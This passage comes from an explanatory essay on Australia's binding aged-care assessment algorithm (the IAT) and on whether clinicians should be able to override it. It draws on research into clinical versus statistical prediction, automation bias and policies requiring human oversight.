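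She learns much less from the level itself, which is a single number with no explanation of which answers mattered. She usually doesn't hear how the person got on afterwards. The department's plan to show assessors how their answers contribute would help them understand the algorithm. To learn whether a level was enough, they would also need to know what happened later, for example whether the person fell, went into hospital or moved to a nursing home.

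### Jobs that need less skill

Deskilling also means redesigning a job so that it requires less ability. A telephone service can do this quickly by hiring different people, even if the nurses who worked there keep all their skills.

England did something like this when NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct, which closed in 2014. At NHS 111, a call handler with no clinical qualification usually answers first and works through questions in software called NHS Pathways. Nurses and other clinicians still work for the service, but they speak mainly to callers the handlers pass on.

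The software made this division of labour possible because its developers had built clinical knowledge into the questions and the rules that follow from the answers. The service lost a nurse's judgement at the start of an ordinary call, such as the decision to ask a caller with chest pain about the banana he had just eaten. This doesn't mean that the former NHS Direct nurses became worse at their work, and many presumably took their skills to other jobs.

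Binding call handlers to the software's result is also easier to justify than binding nurses to it. A handler who has never treated anyone has little basis for deciding that chest pain is only indigestion, so a rule that makes her follow the software or consult a clinician protects the caller. The same rule stops a nurse with 20 years' experience from using knowledge that the service is paying for.

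Redesign may then affect the skills of the nurses who remain. A nurse who hears only the calls that handlers pass on gets more practice with difficult cases and less with simple ones. Her judgment might improve, or she might lose her sense of what an ordinary fever sounds like. The paper on pathology raises a similar concern about future pathologists. To find out, researchers would have to give former NHS Direct nurses and newer NHS 111 nurses the same mixture of recorded calls.

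#### Who the Australian assessors are

Australia hasn't openly replaced its clinical assessors with unqualified staff, but UA.News reports that the Ombudsman found the department had not verified whether all of them held the mandatory clinical qualifications. The department's defence of the IAT depends on its assessors being skilled.

This failure to check does not mean that many assessors are unqualified. The organisations that employ them may have checked thoroughly themselves, although at least one had been recruiting in a hurry. Without a check, neither the department nor the public knows how many unqualified assessors were hired.

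A binding result can also hide a lack of skill. If a qualified nurse and an unqualified recruit both fill in every box, the software produces levels that look equally official. Under the old system, a recruit who didn't understand dementia might have revealed this by recommending something strange. Now the algorithm chooses the level, so a delegate who reads the recruit's tidy assessment has less reason to suspect a problem.

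Unqualified staff would also make any study of lost skill harder to interpret. If the average assessor's judgement were worse in 2027 than in 2024, the cause could be disuse, the departure of experienced assessors, or the hiring of people who never had the skill. The department could settle part of this by checking a list of assessors against Australia's public register of nurses, physiotherapists and occupational therapists.

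## Are decisions better when clinicians can override the algorithm?

The department doesn't know whether all its assessors are qualified, which is one reason not to let them override the algorithm. The government gives other reasons, which would apply even if every assessor were an expert.

At a Senate hearing that Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* dates to 1 April 2026, Greg Pugh's main complaint was that assessors with discretion had treated similar people very differently. He pointed to approvals at level four, then the highest, which were 20–25% overall but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. People had also built up about A$4 billion in unspent package funds, which Pugh took as a sign that assessors had given some of them more than they needed.

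### A fair share of a fixed budget

This is a serious complaint. A widow with bad arthritis shouldn't get less help than an equally frail woman in the next state just because her assessor was stricter.

When money is limited, an assessor's generosity to one person leaves less for others. Near the top of the current scale, moving someone up one level costs about A$20,000 a year, almost enough to fund two people at level 1. The assessor can see that the person she is assessing is struggling, but she can't see the people still waiting for their approved level of help. There were more than 106,000 of them on 30 June, according to Head Topics.

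Discretion may also favour people who argue well or have someone to argue for them, such as a man whose daughter is a nurse, over a man who lives alone and insists that he is fine. When the algorithm's result is binding, pressing the assessor helps only if it changes an answer recorded in the assessment.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, also defends the system as faster. He said in March that the wait for an assessment had fallen from up to ten months to consistently under one month, HelloCare reports. The new workforce and questionnaire could have produced that improvement without a ban on overrides. He has since claimed that returning the decision to assessors could cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months.

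Aged care specialists Kathy Eagar and Paul Sadler, writing in Pearls and Irritations, call these figures unsubstantiated. The cost is hard to interpret because the average gap between neighbouring levels is about A$9,600, so raising all of the roughly 390,000 people on ongoing packages by one level would cost just under A$4 billion a year. Rae's figure must cover several years or assume very large increases. If officials expect assessors to raise levels that often, either the assessors are far too generous or the algorithm often sets levels too low, and a cost estimate can't show which.

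### What the old figures show

Eagar led the design of the classification system used to fund Australian nursing homes, so she is not opposed to sorting people by formula. But she and Sadler reject the government's reading of the money left unspent when the old programme ended, which came to A$4.2 billion across 293,000 people, or about A$14,000 each. They give several reasons why someone might not have spent it.

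A new package took time to set up, and in large parts of the country there were too few workers to provide the services. Needs also rose and fell. Many people saved on purpose because their package had to cover emergencies, such as the weeks after a hospital stay, and they could carry forward any amount. The accounts would not show whether a woman had gone without a cleaner to save for a bathroom rail or because she didn't need one.

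Eagar and Sadler accept that some people got more than they needed, but say nobody has shown how common this was.

Rae later gave one of their explanations too. He blamed providers' limited capacity for the government's A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year, Head Topics reports. The algorithm had been setting levels for eight months of that year. The underspend isn't comparable with the earlier sum, because the government never paid it out, whereas the earlier sum was already in people's packages. Still, a shortage of workers can leave money unspent whether a person or an algorithm sets the levels.

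The gap in level-four approvals is better evidence of inconsistency, though differences in people's health or in how long they had waited for an assessment could explain part of it. Eagar and Sadler also argue that four levels were too few to match funding to needs. If assessors in one state usually rounded up and those in another rounded down, their approvals would differ widely even if they agreed on what each person needed. That would still be unfair, but a finer scale or a written rule on rounding could fix it without a ban on overrides.

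Pugh compared assessors who had seen different people, but to measure inconsistency, the department would need several assessors to judge the same people. That would have been easy in the 2022 trial, which used actors. Comparing approvals before and after the change won't answer the question either, because the levels changed. GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program Data Report* lists eight new levels alongside four carried over from the old packages, and an old level four doesn't match any single new one.

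### Formulas against clinicians

The evidence against overrides is much stronger outside aged care. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In each study, professionals and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a student would do well in training, a prisoner would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would improve. The formula was at least as accurate as the professionals in almost every study, even though some of the formulas did little more than add up a few facts.

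*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while professionals did substantially better in only 6–16%. Experienced professionals fared no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Professionals did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which weakens the argument that an assessor knows best because she has talked to the person.

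One reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time. An assessor may give a fall more weight if another client has just broken a hip.

These studies mostly tested how well people combine information, not how well they collect it. A clinician may be excellent at noticing that a man is hiding his falls but worse than a formula at combining that fact with 30 others to make a prediction. The IAT roughly separates these two tasks, with the assessor collecting the information and the algorithm combining it.

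Meehl also described an exception. A formula based on a man's habits might predict that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Assessors learn similar facts. For example, an old man's need for meals may count as met because a neighbour cooks him dinner every evening, but the neighbour may be moving away next month. If no scored question covers the move, the assessor knows something important that the algorithm doesn't use.

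### When professionals overrule the formula

Professionals who are allowed to make exceptions often make too many. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they also saw the rule's answer. Seeing the answer helped them, but they would have been right more often if they had always accepted it.

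Overrides are also associated with worse results in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers override its recommendations. Managers with more overrides hired workers who left sooner.

Some people are good at overriding algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events. Banning overrides would waste these judges' skill, but allowing unlimited overrides would let their colleagues do harm.

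Whether clinicians are right to override a drug warning seems to depend a good deal on the type of warning. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues found that prescribers dismissed about half of the warnings, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of those dismissals appropriate. The share ranged from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies.

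None of the people in these studies was deciding how much home care to fund, and all were free to disagree, so the studies can't show how assessors behave when they are bound by an algorithm's result. They are still relevant to what might happen if Australia let assessors override the algorithm again. They suggest that an assessor's confidence and experience are poor reasons to assume her changes would improve the result.

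### When the score itself is wrong

The best evidence for overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, county staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from a statistical model trained on past cases and estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. The worker decides whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, investigation was the default, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

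The software miscalculated the score for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out what those scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with details from the call and the family's records.

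This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments on automation bias, in which nurses often accepted bad advice. The Allegheny staff were dealing with real families and had information the model did not use. An Australian assessor who has spent three hours in someone's home is in a similar position. But she may find it harder to spot a level 4 that should have been a level 5 than a call worker does to spot a low score for a frightening call.

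De-Arteaga and her colleagues called a score wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not it predicted what happened to the child. The workers resisted miscalculated scores, which doesn't prove that their judgement was better than a working model's. The result is most relevant to faults like the miscoding of cerebral palsy in Arkansas, which nurses had no power to correct.

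Another study of the same county suggests that discretion can make treatment more equal. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have left a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to nine points, though a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the decisions were more accurate.

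Whether an override helps depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and how selective the assessor is. Suppose the algorithm gives 10 people in 100 the wrong level, and an assessor corrects six of them. She does more good than harm only if she wrongly changes fewer than six of the other 90. If the algorithm is wrong for 30 people and she corrects 18, she can wrongly change up to 17 of the other 70 and still do more good than harm.

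The same arithmetic applies to Mark Aitken's estimate that he disagreed with the IAT eight times out of ten, or for 80 clients in every 100. If the tool had been wrong for only 10 of those 100 clients, at least 70 of his disagreements would have been mistaken, but if it had been wrong for 70, at least 50 would have been justified. We can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how accurate the IAT is.

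### What the IAT has never had to predict

Meehl's argument depends on checking a formula's predictions against outcomes. People can trust a parole formula because they can compare its predictions with how many prisoners later reoffended. The IAT is based on experts' scores instead, and according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, there is no public evidence that its results have been checked against outcomes. The research on formulas therefore supports the general idea of the IAT much more than the tool itself.

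In reply, the government could cite another old experiment, Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a formula to imitate each clinician. On average the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians, because they applied the same reasoning consistently. A formula built on experts' scores might likewise be a little more accurate than the experts.

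But an algorithm that imitates experts also repeats any mistake they make consistently. If the people who scored cases for the IAT underestimated how much supervision someone with dementia needs, the algorithm would do the same in every such case. Goldberg could tell when a formula was wrong because he had the patients' recorded diagnoses. Without a similar record to check the IAT against, such a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

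Taylor Fry, which reviewed the department's trial data in 2023, distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability means that a test gives the same result each time in the same circumstances, and validity means that it measures what it is supposed to. If two women with the same dementia both get level 2 when they need level 5, their results are reliable but not valid. The government's case for the binding rule is about reliability, while most complaints from assessors are about validity. The firm also noted that the department was still working out how to turn recommended services into funding, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

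The data may not have been representative either. Participation in the trial was voluntary, and the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2023) warns that this could have skewed the sample. The trial also missed its targets for First Nations people, people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, and hospital assessments. A formula built on too few people from a group may fit that group badly, although analysts can partly correct for this by giving that group's data more weight.

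Assessors in the trial also doubted the tool's reliability. The department logged 32 comments that the on-screen help was too vague about terms such as "with some help" and "is the need being met". If two assessors understand "some help" differently, they can enter different answers for the same person and get different levels from the fixed rules. Another comment was that a blind person can't fill in the clock used to test cognition. The department has since revised the tool and its guidance, so some of these problems may be gone.

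Checking the IAT against outcomes would be harder than checking a parole formula, because the funding changes the outcome. If a man at level 7 stays out of hospital, he may have needed all that help, or he may have been fine with less. Researchers could instead compare people just above and just below the cut-off between two levels, who would be nearly alike except that one group would get thousands of dollars more each year. If many more of the people just below ended up in hospital, their level was probably too low. The binding rule makes this comparison more reliable because assessors can't openly move people across the cut-off, though some might still do so by adjusting their answers.

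The department may already have the data for a quicker test. From July 2024 until November 2025, assessors filled in the IAT while people still decided the funding. Running the current algorithm on those answers would show how often it disagreed with human decisions and whether its levels were systematically lower, a possibility raised in Open Forum's commentary. The switch from four levels to eight would complicate the comparison, and a disagreement wouldn't show whether the algorithm or the person was right, but the size and direction of the gap would still be useful to know.

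### Why the review figures give no error rate

Without accuracy data, ministers and critics have based their arguments on how many people ask for a review. The same few months of figures produce very different percentages.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| About 800 requests out of more than 180,000 assessments | 0.4% |
| 24 decisions changed out of the first 181 completed reviews | 13% |
| 132 decisions changed out of 606 completed reviews | 22% |
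| 132 decisions changed out of the 224 either changed or affirmed | 59% |

The first two rows come from March and the April hearing. The others use later figures from Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of 989 requests by early June. It had varied or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92. People had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing. These outcomes total 541, leaving 65 finalised requests unexplained.

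If the department counted changed decisions the same way both times, it changed 108 of the 425 decisions it reviewed after the first 181, or about 25%, nearly twice the earlier rate. Reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions, or the early batch may have contained more requests they could quickly dismiss.

SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* reports that Rae used the 0.4% to defend the tool, and that in June the health minister, Mark Butler, called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small". Changed decisions make up only about 0.07% of all assessments. But judging the tool by that share assumes that everyone who didn't ask for a review received the right result, and there are many other reasons not to ask.

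A review can take 90 days, and HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported in April that some families feared a review would lower their level. The Inspector-General of Aged Care says complaints in general put too much of a burden on people who are vulnerable or have been through trauma.

Some people die before their funding arrives. SBS News describes John Wilson, a 91-year-old who was assessed at level 7, worth A$58,000 a year, but given a low priority and a ten-month wait. His daughter, who had worked in intensive care for 28 years, wrote several letters to the minister. He died in late April, and his funding came through three weeks later. The article doesn't mention a request for a review, and if the family never made one, the review statistics don't include his case.

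The statistics also leave out assessors' objections, even those that lead to resignations. Susan Kurrle, president of the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, told SBS News that a number of staff had left because they felt results were wrong and they could do nothing about it.

The 59% is no better as an error rate than the 90% figure quoted against nH Predict, because both probably over-represent people with strong cases. The 59% also leaves out withdrawn requests. Some of the people who withdrew may have given up, and others may have got what they wanted from a fresh assessment. Pugh said the requests concerned decisions by assessment organisations, which could include decisions the algorithm didn't make.

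The rise in requests is also hard to interpret. There were 170 in all of 2024–25 according to Liao, or 178 according to SBS News, and then 989 within about seven months. The increase would be even steeper if the total had reached 989 by March, as SBS News reports. More wrong results could explain the rise, but so could greater awareness, after months of news coverage, that people could make a request.

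The estimated number of errors depends almost entirely on how many affected people come forward. If one in ten people with a correctable error got it changed on review, the 132 changes would imply 1,320 errors, or about 0.7% of 180,000 assessments. If only one in a hundred did, they would imply 13,200, or about 7%. Neither number includes errors caused by a bad rule, which reviewers probably can't correct. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, gave SBS News a "conservative" estimate of within 1%, or up to 1,800 people.

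Measuring the algorithm's error rate would require a random sample of, say, 1,000 people, including people who never complained. Clinicians would first have to agree on what makes a level wrong, then reassess each person without seeing the algorithm's level. If they found 100 levels wrong, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 12%. Having two clinicians assess some of the same people would show whether they disagree as much as the old assessors supposedly did.

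## What would keep clinical judgement in use?

Nobody has measured how often the IAT sets the wrong level, but since June 2026 the Australian government, the Senate and the Ombudsman have all proposed remedies. These differ mainly in who may act on a disagreement with the IAT's result.

The 81-year-old woman with dementia in the earlier example walks well but forgets that the stove is on. Suppose her assessor answers every question accurately and thinks she needs level 5, but the algorithm gives her level 2.

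### Correcting the answers

Until 29 June 2026, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it. If she had entered a wrong answer, the older person had to request a formal review, which could take 90 days, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). Now the delegate can send the questionnaire back once, with up to 2,500 characters of notes on each part that needs another look. The assessor makes the changes she thinks are needed and finalises it again. The delegate then sees the old and new results.

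The Medical Republic wrote that this change, together with a plan to show assessors more about how the tool works, appeared to be "a gradual reintroduction of human oversight". However, in the same instructions, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing still bans assessors from changing ongoing levels and tells delegates not to approve an assessment in which the assessor has done so.

HelloCare also reported that if the second result differs from the first, the assessor's manager decides which is more appropriate. This would give the manager some real discretion, though not much. But the department's steps for handling a returned questionnaire don't include this choice, so the claim is doubtful.

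The new power does not help the woman with dementia, because her answers were right the first time. It could help someone whose assessor had recorded the need for supervision as already met because an exhausted husband was providing it, if the delegate's notes led the assessor to reconsider.

### Sending the case upward

On the morning of 2 July, with the Senate about to vote on an override bill, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a different solution. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that Rae planned to consult over the winter on legislation letting delegates escalate a case to the System Governor (the legal title of the department's Secretary, its most senior official), who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to matter only for the few people whose needs the tool failed to capture properly.

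The government announced a new review route on 16 October, according to Social Mag. It appears to develop the July promise further. Head Topics describes the route as already established, but EconoTimes reports that the government expects it to begin in January 2027 and to cover only exceptional circumstances.

Liao reports that the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints about aged care, called the idea sensible. The Network also wanted to know how people could appeal and what would happen when their circumstances changed. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman welcomed the route but doubted it was enough.

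His doubt seems justified in the case of the woman with dementia. Her assessor would have to persuade a delegate, who would have to persuade an official, and neither would have met her. Her case might also not count as exceptional. Many people with dementia can walk and wash, and if the algorithm gives too little weight to their need for supervision, it does so for all of them. An escalation route is better suited to rare cases that the rule's designers didn't foresee than to a fault in the rule itself.

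Assessors completed roughly 40,000 assessments a month between November 2025 and March 2026. If delegates escalated one in a hundred, the department would receive about 400 cases a month. An assessor who makes 400 visits a year would have four of her cases escalated. She would have to keep forming her own view of the right level to identify those four, but she would get little practice at defending it.

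### The Senate's bill

The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would give the assessor herself the power to decide, so the woman's assessor could use her professional judgement to reject level 2. The Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill, and it passed the Senate on 2 July with only Labor voting against. According to supporting documents quoted in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026), the IAT would function "in a supporting capacity only".

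The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a reassessment. If 5% of the 180,000 people assessed by March asked for one, assessors would have to make 9,000 extra visits. At two visits a day, that is about a year's work for 20 people.

Accounts differ on which results assessors could override. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, assessors could override the tool when it had under-identified someone's needs or priority. HelloCare describes a power to vary any inaccurate result. If the first account is right, overrides could only raise levels. Older people would not risk being moved to a lower level, but every override would cost money, and assessors couldn't correct a level that was too high.

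The same morning, the government offered human intervention only in "outlier" cases, an offer that The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) dismissed as minor. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the government's willingness to change the law and said it had supplied more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when their clients have more funding, so these examples need independent checking, but they would be a useful start for anyone looking for a pattern.

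The bill is not law. Labor has a large majority in the House of Representatives, so a vote there depends on the government, and none appears to have taken place by early December. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking the bill. Campaigners wrote the petition, but the lack of a vote is consistent with their accusation.

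### The Ombudsman, the committee and the review

The Ombudsman recommended in October that delegates be able to substitute a decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Several news reports say he wanted assessors to have this power, but EconoTimes specifies delegates. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

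A delegate hasn't met the woman with dementia, but she reads many assessors' work and can tell if one finds nearly everybody exceptional. Giving the delegate the power would also put two clinicians' reasons on the record. The assessor would still have to make an argument, which exercises her judgement more than pressing a button to accept a level.

In November, the Senate committee examining Support at Home issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. According to Head Topics, the committee wants the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, which suggests a role for the assessor. Labor's senators withheld further comment until the final report, now due in November 2027.

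An independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities should report in the first half of 2027. It is separate from the three-month review of the priority mechanism announced in June, which left out human oversight. If the independent reviewers found that the algorithm gives too little weight to supervision, the government could change the rules for everyone with dementia. Unlike an override, that change would also reach people whose assessors never noticed a problem. But better rules alone would not give assessors more opportunities to judge funding levels.

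| Remedy | Position in early December 2026 | Who could change the level if every answer is accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the answers | In force since 29 June | Nobody |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | Due in January 2027 | The System Governor, under the July plan |
| Override bill | Passed the Senate only | The assessor |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Noted by the department | The delegate |
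| Senate committee's recommendation | Interim; no change to the law | A clinician, at the point of assessment |
| Independent review | Due in the first half of 2027 | Nobody directly, but it could lead to new rules |

### Rights to disagree in Europe and America

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and healthcare services.

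These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

Article 14 might not cover a European version of the IAT. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the IAT's priority points are such rules. The classification algorithm is less clearly excluded, because its regression weights may come from data. Even where the Act applies, the overseer needn't be the nurse who examined the patient, so a hospital could probably comply by giving the authority to her supervisor.

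In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act for putting the duty to address automation bias mainly on providers, although the workplace also affects how much people defer to an algorithm. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a nurse another ten minutes with each patient.

American rules have concentrated on insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's algorithm must also consider the patient's own history and can't rely solely on group data. For Medicare Advantage, the federal Medicare agency told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending a patient's post-hospital care. Former naviHealth staff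 complained that nH Predict was used in almost exactly this way.

Rules like these protect a patient's right to a human decision more than a nurse's right to make it. An insurer can comply by having a doctor sign each refusal while keeping a coordinator's target in place. AB 858, a 2021 Californian bill that did not become law, came closer to what nurses have asked for. It would have let workers who provide direct patient care override health software and clinical guidelines when their professional judgement required it, and barred employers from retaliating against them.

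### Green's objection

Many institutions treat human oversight as a basic safeguard. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls it essential, along with transparency and review. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that oversight does what people expect. He examined 41 policies that call for it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

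Green argues first that people are mostly bad at checking algorithms. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Second, he argues that a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it, and that this person can take the blame when something goes wrong.

Experiments on automation bias support the first argument, though the Allegheny call workers who resisted miscalculated scores show that it isn't always true. The second argument fits Australia's delegates fairly well, because officials called them a check and balance on a result they had no power to change.

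Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. His objection is therefore not a case for binding assessors. By his standard, the government shouldn't have removed the override without testing the finished algorithm. Parliament also shouldn't assume that restoring the override would be enough, because an assessor who has accepted every level for a year might keep accepting them.

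### Deciding before seeing the answer

Making people commit to their own answer before they see an algorithm's can reduce deference. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online, who chose ingredients to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before a simulated AI gave its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

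In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. Answering first seems to make people more independent of the AI, which improves decisions only if their own answers are good enough.

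Australia could adopt this design and keep the algorithm's result binding. The assessor could enter the level she expects before the software shows her the result. She would practise the judgement that the rule has removed from her job, and the department would have a record of every disagreement, including those that never reach a review. Nobody appears to have tried this with staff bound by a result. Some might enter anything to get past the screen, since their answer would change nothing for the client.

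### Written reasons

Requiring a reason for each override makes people override less. The best test is *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016), a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 American practices. In one arm, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that didn't call for one had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record.

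Over 18 months, the rate of such prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with this prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The researchers attributed seven percentage points of the drop to the prompt.

That was a good result because the guideline was right and most of the departures were mistakes. The same friction would be harmful where the algorithm is wrong. An assessor with a second visit that afternoon might accept the algorithm's level 2 because changing it to level 5 would mean writing a paragraph to justify it.

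Holding people accountable for accuracy avoids this problem, at least in the laboratory. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. A hospital could similarly ask nurses to give a short reason for accepting or rejecting the advice in a random sample of cases, though this seems to be untested.

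### Checking acceptances too

Most proposed audits cover overrides, because these are easy to find. Suppose an algorithm gives the wrong level to 100 of 1,000 people. Assessors correct 50 of these levels and wrongly change 20 correct ones. An auditor who reads all 70 overrides will catch the 20 mistakes but miss the 50 wrong levels that assessors accepted. If she also reads 100 of the 930 acceptances, she should find about five wrong levels, enough to show that assessors are accepting some of the algorithm's errors.

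Telling professionals how they are doing generally helps a little. *Audit and Feedback* (Ivers and colleagues, 2012), a Cochrane review of 140 randomised trials, found that such feedback typically raised compliance with desired practice by 4.3 percentage points. Those trials concerned ordinary clinical work, and no published trial appears to have compared auditing overrides alone with auditing both overrides and acceptances.

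A related method is to show people the algorithm's errors during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a fault-finding aid. Those who met some of the aid's errors during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. Training for assessors could include accurately completed questionnaires to which the algorithm assigned a level that an expert panel considers wrong. The department would then have to say publicly which levels are wrong, and it has so far had no independent way of establishing that.

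In Australia, every ongoing home support level is an acceptance of the algorithm's result, so audits there would have to examine acceptances. The Ombudsman asked for stronger audits. Auditors who checked only whether the answers were accurate would approve the woman's level 2.

### Practice without the tool

Pilots offer the closest comparison for skills that automation leaves unused. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out what to do when an instrument failed. Pilots who usually let their minds wander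 while the automation flew did worse on these tasks.

This fits the worry about assessors' sense of how much help is enough. But the study tested pilots once, so it can't show that regular practice would have kept their skills up.

Working without the tool some of the time may not be enough to preserve skill. In the colonoscopy studies, Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they already worked without AI on some days, while detection held up in Japan, where half the rooms had no AI. Neither hospital system designed those sessions as training, and nobody seems to have run a trial comparing nurses or assessors who practise without the tool with those who don't.

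Assessors would need feedback for practice to be worth the time. Once a month, two assessors could visit the same person, each write down a level before seeing the algorithm's, and discuss any differences. Six months later, the department could tell them whether the person had fallen, gone into hospital or left half the money unspent.
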